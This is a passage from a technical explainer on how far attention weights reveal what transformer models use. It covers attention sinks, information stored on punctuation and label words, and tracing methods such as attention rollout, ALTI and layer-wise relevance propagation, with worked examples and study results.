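Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the value vector of a no-op sink barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but blocking attention to the sink changed it much more. For a broadcast sink, both interventions had large effects. Even for broadcast sinks, replacing the sink's value with one from a different image did much less damage than inserting the value of an ordinary token. So broadcast sinks affect the output, but what they broadcast appears to be largely the same for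 every image and carries little information about the particular input.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. A start marker at the first position can't pass on any information about the text, because it can't attend to later tokens and so its vector is the same for every prompt. The case is less clear for sinks further into a text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists delimiters among the tokens that become sinks in language models. A punctuation mark can also store content from the words before it.

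### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. In gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, the model multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the input. A factor near zero makes the output close to zero, whatever the attention weights are. According to Ran-Milo, sinks don't appear in models with gated attention.

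Fesser and colleagues got a more mixed result when they trained vision transformers with and without the same kind of gate. Gating cut no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to 0.00, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Accuracy on a standard image classification test was similar, at 60.2% without gating and 61.0% with it. They interpret this as the model no longer needing sinks to switch heads off but relying on them more to share information. Language models may behave differently, since their first token can't collect information from the rest of the input the way an image patch can.

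Gating may make attention maps look cleaner, but it also introduces a new way to misread them. In a model without gating, the heatmap of an inactive head usually has a bright column at the sink token. In a gated model, the weights could fall on a meaningful word while the gate multiplies the result by nearly zero. A heatmap of the weights wouldn't show this, so an auditor would also need to check the gate values.

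### Why filtering out sinks changes the map

Most models in use today weren't designed to avoid sinks, so analysts often delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, recommend this as a standard step. They studied NLLB-200, a model from Meta that translates between 200 languages, and measured which tokens of the English source sentence it attended to while writing a translation. The shares for four African languages were:

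| Language | Content | Punctuation | Language tags | Special markers, mainly end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17–20% of the attention. Mutisya and Mugane argue that the model's vocabulary determines these sinks, whereas position determines the sinks in other language models. Their data don't really separate the two explanations, because the end-of-sentence marker is always the same token and always in the same place. The language tag also appears in every sentence but gets only about 2%, so appearing in every sentence isn't enough to make a token a sink.

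Researchers measured how evenly a model spread its attention over the source sentence before and after removing non-content tokens. The score rose from 36.7% to 70.7%, and they concluded that raw attention understates the true figure by almost half. But removing any dominant token would raise this score. If one token in a 22-token sentence has 83% of the weight and the rest share the remainder equally, removing that token raises the score from 26% to 100%, regardless of how the model uses the words.

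Filtering revealed very little new about the difference between two ways of running the model. The gap between their scores was 22% of the higher score before filtering and 24% after. The paper reports that filtering revealed a hidden difference because the gap grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, but both scores had roughly doubled.

A more general problem is that rescaling inflates the heads that were doing the least. Suppose one head is almost entirely on the sink and another is reading two words, X and Y:

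| | Sink | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.143 | 0.317 |
| Average after filtering each head | – | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the raw average, Y has more than twice the weight of X. Filtering multiplies the remaining weights in Head 1 by 50 and those in Head 2 by only 1.1. X then has the higher average, purely because of a head that gave 2% of its attention to words. Mutisya and Mugane filter each head separately before averaging, so their corrected maps have this weakness. Averaging before filtering would keep Y's weight higher, at 0.69 to 0.31, but would still hide how little attention Head 1 gave to words. It is safer to keep the sink in the map and report its share, or to weight attention by the length of the value vectors, which shrinks a no-op sink without inflating anything else.

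Filtering also requires deciding in advance which tokens are sinks. Su and colleagues point out that a sink must contribute little to the task as well as receive high attention. An instruction such as "answer in French" might receive attention from every later position because the output depends on it. A rule that automatically deleted the tokens with the most attention would then remove the most important part of the prompt.

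### Why removing a sink can break a model

Attention sinks also complicate ablation, which an auditor who distrusts attention weights might use instead. Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with a start marker at the beginning of every text. With the marker in place, 91% of heads had a sink and the prediction error was 2.69. When they left the marker out at test time, the sinks disappeared and the error rose to 7.56. That increase is roughly equivalent to going from 15 equally likely next tokens to 1,900.

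Ablation would rank the start marker as the most important token in the text, even though it is the same in every text and carries no information about any of them. Removing it presumably does damage because heads that had been adding little to the output now have to put their weight on real words, which adds irrelevant information at every position. Results from a second model, trained without a fixed marker, support this explanation. That model used whatever token came first as its sink, so it still had one when the marker was missing, and its error barely changed (2.69 with the marker and 2.70 without).

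A gradient check and an ablation can give opposite results for the same sink token. Slightly changing how much attention a sink receives has almost no effect, as Clark's team found for BERT's separator token, but removing the sink entirely can put many heads in a state that never occurred in training.

The tests that Fesser and colleagues used on images suggest a better approach than deleting the token, which is to zero only its value vector and leave the attention weights unchanged. If little changes, the token was probably a no-op sink. A large change wouldn't prove that the token carried relevant content, because some models depend on a constant contribution from their sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token accounted for 14% of the contribution, even though its vector depends on nothing that comes after it. A researcher can then replace the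 value vector with one from the same position in an unrelated text. If zeroing changes the answer but the replacement doesn't, the model depended on the sink but got no information about this text from it.

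## Information stored on punctuation and other summary tokens

Some commas and full stops are attention sinks, which contribute little information, but others are summary tokens, where the model has stored information about the preceding words. A later token that attends to such a comma picks up information about the whole phrase, even if it gives almost no weight to the words in the phrase.

### How a comma comes to hold information

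Suppose a text begins with "John hates parties," and later continues with "John feels". The model can use the comma to store information about John's dislike of parties. In an early layer, a head at the comma's position attends to "hates" and adds information from that token to the comma's residual stream. In a later layer, a head at "feels" attends to the comma. The model computes the comma's value vector from its residual stream at that layer, so the vector contains the stored information.

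For example, suppose one direction in the residual stream represents sentiment, with "hates" at −3 and the comma initially at 0, and both heads copy sentiment unchanged. If the early head gives "hates" a weight of 0.6, the comma moves to −1.8. If the later head then gives the comma a weight of 0.5 and "hates" a weight of 0.02, it adds −0.90 from the comma and −0.06 from "hates". All of this sentiment came from "hates", but a heatmap of the later head would show almost no attention to that word.

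### The "John hates parties," experiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family. It was the smallest version that could do their task. The task uses stories in which one person hates parties, another loves them, and both get an invitation to a gala. Each story ends with a phrase such as "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous".

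Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words. This was also true when the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, so the comma wasn't an attention sink with a value vector close to zero.

The heads that attended to the comma did so from the second "John" and from "feels". At the final word, "very", the most important heads then attended most to those two tokens. The information therefore moved in at least three steps: from the phrase to the comma, from the comma to "John" and "feels", and from those two words to "very". An attention map for the final position would be brightest on two words that express no sentiment.

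To measure how much the comma mattered, the team made a flipped version of each story, in which John loves parties and the other person hates them. They reran the original story with some of its value vectors replaced by those from the flipped version, and recorded the change in the logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one).

During these runs, the researchers froze the attention patterns, so every head kept its original attention weights. Otherwise, a head might have attended elsewhere when a comma was altered, making the comma look less important than it was. When they patched only the words, they also held the commas at their original values so that the words' flipped sentiment couldn't reach the commas.

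| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Words only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore carried about as much of the relevant information as all the words before them combined. These figures describe how information moved through the model in the original run. If the attention weights had been free to change, the model might have partly compensated for an altered comma.

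The team also tested whether distance matters by writing stories in which each preference ended with a full stop ("John loves parties.") and adding irrelevant sentences after it, such as a description of John's red hat. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22, where patching the full stops had a larger effect than patching the phrases.

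The trend is clear, but it is based on only four lengths and one kind of filler. The starting ratio of 0.29 is also far below the ratio of almost 1 for commas in the first experiment, so the wording of a story seems to matter a lot. Auditors are most likely to want a shortcut for long documents, but if the trend continues in longer texts, a low weight on a word will be especially weak evidence there.

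### Sentiment in film reviews

The stories are artificial, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment, and they now removed each vector's component along it.

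| Intervention | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | Over 99% | Less than 1% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | −71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Replace each comma's whole vector with an average comma | 81% | −17% |

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, on a task where chance is 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, but lowered the logit difference only about a quarter as much.

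Replacing a comma's whole vector did about as much damage as removing only its sentiment, so the model seems to have used the commas almost entirely for sentiment in this task. These averages include every comma, even those that didn't end a phrase expressing an opinion, so the commas that did may matter more than the averages suggest.

### Positions and words

The attention maps in these experiments are accurate. The comma's column is bright because heads read from the comma's position. But by the middle layers, the vector at that position may mostly contain information about other words, so it is a mistake to equate the position with the word or mark printed there.

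Both of the auditor's claims can therefore be wrong. A reader who sees high attention on the comma may conclude that the model was using punctuation, when it was actually using information stored at the comma's position. Low attention on "hates" may also suggest that the model ignored John's feelings, even though that word determined the answer. Similarly, a lending model could copy an applicant's postcode onto the full stop at the end of the address and read it from there. Every head that contributes directly to the decision would then show little attention on the postcode itself.

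### Label words

Models also store information on ordinary words. Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on short reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Two heads copied sentiment from the review's adjective and verb onto this second "movie", and later heads read it from there, while other heads read the adjective and verb directly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied a similar effect in prompts that teach a task by example. For example, a prompt might contain a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review for the model to label. They hypothesized that early layers gather information about the examples at label words such as "Positive", and that later layers move it from there to the final position. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four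 classification tasks.

To test the first half, they set the attention from the label words to all earlier tokens to zero. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen words also had little effect. The label words therefore needed to collect information in the early layers.

The team then tried to replace the examples with what the model had stored about them. They computed the vectors at the label words and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:", and gave the model only those vectors plus the new text to classify. For comparison, they supplied the same labels and formatting as plain text, without the stored vectors. They also tried the stored vectors of random words in place of the labels. Average accuracy across the four tasks was:

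| What the model received | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Stored vectors of label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Label words as text | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| Stored vectors of random words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Best of 20 random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The second and third rows involve the same printed words, but GPT-J was almost 15 points more accurate with the stored vectors, so the positions held much more information than the words printed there. The label words weren't the only positions that stored useful information, since the best random set came within about three points of them in GPT-J. The label vectors also didn't work without the formatting vectors.

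This study also found that, in later layers, the attention weights from the final position to the label words predicted fairly well which label the model would choose. They scored close to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention to "Positive" was informative because the vector at that position held information about positive examples. An auditor still couldn't tell from the weights which words in those examples had mattered.

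### Do all models store information on punctuation?

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, compared three small models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and Gemma (2 billion). They fine-tuned each to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the vectors at some tokens to zero after a given layer. They counted punctuation as necessary at that layer if zeroing the full stops and question marks greatly reduced accuracy, and as sufficient if the model stayed accurate when they zeroed everything else.

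Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers but in only one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

The GPT-2 result is hard to interpret. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in five layers, which are the model's last five. In the example prompt, the question mark is also the final token, where a model normally produces its answer, so by the last few layers the answer has to be at that position whatever token is there. Full stops alone were also sufficient in one layer, which is odd, because a full stop that comes before the question can't contain any information about it. Either the real prompts had a different format from the example, or high accuracy in this test doesn't require information about the question.

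Zeroing also puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. In GPT-2's layer 4, accuracy was high when only the question mark was left, but fell as the team restored more of the other words while keeping the full stops at zero. They suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, whether a token counts as sufficient depends partly on what else the researcher has removed.

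A second experiment provides better evidence because it swaps content instead of deleting it. The team took the vector at the first full stop of one prompt, after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", and inserted it at the first full stop of another prompt, after "Dave is nice". They then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the inserted fact rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma barely responded. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping all of the first sentence except its full stop ceased to work at around the same layer. This fits the idea that the fact moves from the words to the full stop at that point.

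It isn't clear why Gemma is different. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that context length might explain it, and they rank Gemma's as the longest, but their table lists 8,000 tokens for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek. They also mention that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model. The three models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference is responsible, and an auditor would have to test each model separately.

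### Recovering a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined one token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to regenerate the text before that token. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. This held across several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models.

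They also deleted punctuation from prompts and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
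| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues connect these drops with the information stored on punctuation, and the larger drops on long texts fit that explanation. But deleting punctuation also makes it harder to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, and the resulting text looks unlike most of what the model saw in training. Either problem could lower accuracy even if punctuation stored no information.

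The researchers tried to address this by asking GPT-4o to delete only the punctuation and common words that could be removed without changing the meaning, but accuracy still fell. However, on BABILong this selective deletion lowered Mistral's and Qwen's accuracy slightly more than deleting all punctuation and common words, so it probably wasn't a reliable control. Deletion can also hide where information is stored, because if the comma after "parties" is removed, the model may store the same information on the next word.

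### Evidence from larger models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar reconstruction test on seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. They focused on the full stop because it is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. For each model, they took the full stop's vector at five depths and trained a separate network to rebuild the sentence from it.

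For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", the rebuilt text was perfect for every model at every depth. It usually matched the original word for word more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time for complex sentences.

Gemma-3-27B was among these models, although Chauhan's team had found that a smaller Gemma relied little on full stops. The two results are compatible, because information can be present at a position without the model using it. The network trained to rebuild the sentences could recover the simple ones even after the first layer. An attention head that spreads its weight over a five-word sentence will leave some trace of every word at the full stop, and a trained network can pick up traces that the language model doesn't use. McCoy and colleagues make the same point about their test, since the new network rebuilt the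 sentences, not the language model.

The researchers therefore ran a second set of experiments on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, using arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They replaced the model's vectors for the input with approximations built from a formula. The best approximations, in which each vector described earlier tokens as well as its own, did better than those in which each vector described only its own token. They kept average accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. This is evidence that GPT-OSS uses information about earlier words that it has stored at later positions.

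The team then edited the vectors to make the model behave as if one word had been swapped for another, or as if "polite" had moved from the object of a sentence to its subject. For swaps, editing only the word's own position worked almost as well as editing every position that held information about it, but for moves it worked much less well. This suggests that in GPT-OSS a word's identity is stored mostly at the word's own position, while information about how words relate to each other is spread over many tokens.

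An attention map of such a model may show which words it used more reliably than how it represented the relations between them. But these tasks require the exact words of the input, which probably makes the model more likely to attend to them again. Judging whether John likes parties requires only the gist, which the model can store at a comma.

### Telling a storing comma from a sink

A comma that receives a lot of attention could be storing information or acting as an attention sink, and some studies don't distinguish the two. *SepSeq* (2026), which inserts separators into long sequences of numbers, describes separators both as sinks and as carriers of information about the preceding segment. The type of token doesn't show which role it plays. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for sinks that form in a model's middle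 layers. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of these sinks were line breaks, 14% were the digit "1" and 4% were commas.

Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its residual stream vector and the first token's is above 0.95. Like the first token, these sinks have very long residual stream vectors and short keys and values.

A token can act as an attention sink at some layers and not others, so a check for sinks has to be done at the right layer. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens that became sinks looked ordinary until layer 22. The sinks studied lasted from 2 to 22 layers. A comma could therefore store information in the first half of a network and act as a sink in the second.

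One existing criterion identifies sinks by large values in a fixed set of coordinates, but *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that it wrongly labelled meaningful tokens as sinks. Checking what the token itself attends to can help. In models that process several images, *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) found that the markers between images receive a lot of attention, as sinks do, but attend mainly to their own image. A marker would need to do this to store information about its image, although the pattern doesn't prove that it stores anything.

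The most direct test is the value-swapping test for sinks, with a matching text in place of an unrelated one. For "John hates parties,", an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write a matching text that differs only in the relevant fact, such as "John loves parties,", with the same number of tokens.
2. Run both texts and save the comma's value vectors in every layer.
3. Run the original again with its attention weights frozen, and set the comma's value vectors to zero.
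4. Repeat the run with the value vectors from the matching text instead of zeros.

The results should separate stores from the two kinds of sink that Fesser's team described:

| | No-op sink | Broadcast sink | Storing comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | High | High | Often high |
| Length of value vector | Short | Normal | Normal |
| Effect of zeroing the values | Small | Large | Usually noticeable |
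| Effect of values from the matching text | Almost none | Small | Answer moves toward "excited" |

The last row is decisive because the comma holds different information in the two texts only if it stores John's preference. Using a matching text also helps isolate the cause, since a vector from an unrelated text might change the answer for many reasons, while the comma's vector from "John loves parties," should differ mainly in what it contains about John's preference.

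An auditor could also test whether the information reaches the comma directly from "hates" by blocking the comma from attending to that word in early layers, much as Wang's team did with label words. Blocking a few words is safer than blocking everything before the comma, because Li, Jiang and colleagues found that a token in Llama-2 can become a sink when it can't attend to any earlier position.

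If swapping the comma's values changes nothing, the model may still have used the fact. It could have read "hates" directly or stored the same information on another token, such as the "and" after the comma. So the auditor should also swap the values of the words alone, and of the words and comma together, as Tigges and colleagues did. If the combined swap has no effect either, the next step is to include later tokens.

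## Tracing information through many layers

A late-layer attention map shows which positions a head attended to, but by then each position's vector combines information from many words. For example, the vector at the comma in "John hates parties," includes information from the words before it. Several methods try to trace that information back to the original words.

### How far words mix

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing by running 408 texts, averaging 58 tokens, through the 12-layer BERT. They used gradients to score how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position and layer, then scaled the scores to sum to 100% for each vector.

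| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, almost 90% of the measured contribution to a typical vector came from other tokens. The position's own token contributed just over 10%, far more than the 1.7% it would have contributed if all 58 tokens had equal shares. Nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones, so a high attention weight in a late layer may still point to roughly the right part of a text.

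The vectors also remained recognisable. After training a linear transformation, the team could match 93% of last-layer vectors to the right input token. A vector can therefore be identifiable as a comma's even when much of its content comes from other words.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace information back to the input using only attention weights. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It has three steps:

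1. Average the weights over all heads in each layer, which gives one table A per layer.
2. Average each table with the identity matrix I, which has a 1 where a position reads from itself and a 0 everywhere else. This gives Â = 0.5A + 0.5I. The identity matrix represents the residual stream.
3. Multiply the tables for all L layers: R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁.

The multiplication finds every route from an input token to a later position, multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the results.

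A hypothetical two-layer model reads "hates", a comma and a final token. In layer 1, the comma attends to "hates" with a weight of 0.9 and to itself with 0.1, while each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final token attends to the comma with a weight of 0.7, to "hates" with 0.05 and to itself with 0.25.

Averaging with the identity matrix halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight each position gives itself. The comma's weight on "hates" in layer 1 becomes 0.45. In layer 2, the final token's weights become 0.35 on the comma, 0.025 on "hates" and 0.625 on itself. Information from "hates" can reach the final token by two routes:

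- It can stay at its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2: 1 × 0.025 = 0.025.
- It can move to the comma in layer 1 and on from there in layer 2: 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575.

Rollout therefore gives "hates" a score of 0.1825, compared with 0.05 in the raw last-layer map. The comma's score falls from 0.7 to 0.1925.

These scores depend heavily on the second step. If you multiply the original tables without the identity matrix, "hates" gets 0.68. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) criticises rollout for assuming that attention and the residual stream always have equal influence.

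### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that could pass between an input token and the final position. In the example, the direct route from "hates" can carry 0.025 and the route through the comma can carry 0.35, for a total of 0.375. The method calculates each token's flow separately, so the scores need not sum to 1.

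| Input token | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hates" | 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.375 |
| Comma | 0.70 | 0.1925 | 0.35 |
| Final token | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model needs "key" and should disregard "cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker, recorded the effect on the probability of the right answer, and calculated the rank correlation between these effects and each method's scores. The averages over 2,000 sentences were:

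| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did about as well in the first layer as rollout and flow did in the last. This fits the mixing explanation, because heads in the first layer read vectors that still represent individual words. However, the model was small and trained for one task, and rollout predicts the effects of ablation poorly in several other models.

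Rollout takes very little computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, describes flow as requiring too much computation to test on large language models.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights. So in the two-layer example, "hates" would still score 0.1825 if the comma's value vector in layer 2 were close to zero, or if a multilayer perceptron had erased the comma's information about "hates" after layer 1.

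Rollout's numbers are also all zero or positive, so two routes that push the answer in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The scores don't depend on which answer you want to explain, so "excited" and "nervous" would get the same map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout to audit image classifiers, acknowledges this limitation.

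Attention sinks cause a further problem in models that generate text. Suppose every later position gives the first token an average weight of 0.8 in every layer. Averaging with the identity matrix reduces this to 0.4, so the other tokens keep 60% of their combined score at each layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so none of its score returns to the other tokens. After ten layers, the other tokens share 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the total. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models that read in both directions, and warned that both methods would be biased towards early tokens in models that generate text.

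Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer only to what rollout calculates, not to the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

### Adding value vectors and feed-forward layers

Ferrando and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights with a better measure of contribution. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), splits the output of each attention block into one vector per input position. Each vector reflects the attention weights, value vectors, residual stream and rescaling. A position gets a high score if its vector is close to the block's total output.

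For example, suppose each vector is a single number and three positions contribute 7, 4 and −1 to an output of 10. Their distances from the output are 3, 6 and 11. ALTI subtracts each distance from the size of the output and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 7, 4 and 0. Dividing these by their total gives final scores of 64%, 36% and 0%. A position that opposes the output gets the same score as one that contributes nothing.

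The team tested ALTI on BERT using short film reviews. ALTI scored 0.317 for comprehensiveness (higher is better), compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method. The team also compared two other versions of ALTI that combined the layers in the same way. The one that measured distance differently scored 0.300, and the one that scored contributions by vector length got 0.134. Multiplying tables across layers can therefore work reasonably well if the tables measure contributions accurately.

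ALTI needs no extra runs of the model, though it has to calculate a vector for every pair of positions in each layer. It stops before the feed-forward layer and ignores the final step that turns vectors into an answer, so it can't show which tokens support one answer over another.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses value zeroing, which takes the feed-forward layer into account. To measure how much position i depends on position j in one layer, the method sets j's value vectors to zero in every head, leaves the attention weights unchanged and recalculates the layer's output at i. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs. The method then combines the scores from all layers using rollout.

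The researchers tested value zeroing on grammar tasks in which one word determines the right answer. The rank correlation between its scores and the effects of ablation was 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.31 in a version fine-tuned for the tasks. For ALTI, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.19. Value zeroing did best of the methods tested, but its correlations were still weak.

Value zeroing also has to recalculate every layer once for each token, so a 1,000-token text takes roughly as much computation as 1,000 ordinary runs. An auditor could instead remove each token in turn with a similar amount of computation. Value zeroing gives more information about the layers where tokens mix, but a cosine distance shows only that a vector changed, not whether the change helped or hurt the answer.

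### Working backwards from the answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of a chosen answer and divides it among the components that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. For an ordinary linear layer, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of output j and zᵢⱼ is the amount that input i contributes to it. If contributions of 5 and −1 produce an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs get relevances of 5 and −1. The total stays the same, and tokens that count against the answer can get negative scores.

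Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) adapted this approach to transformers in *XAI for Transformers*, after finding a problem with a common method that multiplies each input by its gradient. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, so making a vector 1% longer barely changes the result. The gradient method therefore assigns almost no relevance to anything that passes through this step. Ali and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant, which preserves the relevance.

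They also treat attention weights as constants, so all of a head's relevance passes to its value vectors. Later work calls this method CP-LRP. It takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient calculation. However, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations didn't apply LRP rules inside the feed-forward layers.

CP-LRP gives a token no credit for influencing where a head attends. To address this, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half of a head's relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It also takes about one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues reported that it was more faithful than existing methods on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

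### Why treating attention weights as constants helped

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions using BERT and film reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They calculated leave-one-out scores by masking each token in turn and recording the change in the predicted answer's logit. In a second test, they removed tokens from least to most relevant, and then in the opposite order. A larger gap between the two results means the method better separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

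| Test | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Removal gap, SST | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Removal gap, IMDB | 6.36 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP in only one of these four comparisons, and slightly worse in another. You et al. suggest two reasons why AttnLRP can diverge from leave-one-out.

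AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of a calculation. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and each multiplication splits relevance equally. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 either way, because setting any input to zero makes the result zero. When the team built two versions of a small image classifier that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

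The other reason is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes. For example, two tokens with scores of 10 each get weights of 0.5. Lowering one score slightly reduces that token's weight by about a quarter as much. If the score drops to 0, the straight line predicts that the weight will fall by 2.5, but it can't fall by more than 0.5. Removing a token can easily change a score by 10.

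Treating the weights as constants avoids both the softmax approximation and the equal split, so the comparison can't separate their contributions to the error. Switching to CP-LRP's rule helped most in the middle and later layers, several of which had flatter attention. Where a head attends may still matter, but on SST, AttnLRP's attempt to account for it seems to have added more error than useful information.

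Both versions may also miss the influence of word order. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the information that models use to represent position, so they lose some of the relevance. This could matter a lot in GPT-2, whose attention sink depends on position.

### Why a head attended where it did

The "Aunt Sally" example showed that knowing which token a head read may not explain much. Kamath and colleagues developed a method to explain why the head attended to that token. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

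An attention score before the softmax is a product of the vectors at two positions. Replacing each vector with its features therefore turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (d_f · W d_g) + bias and error terms

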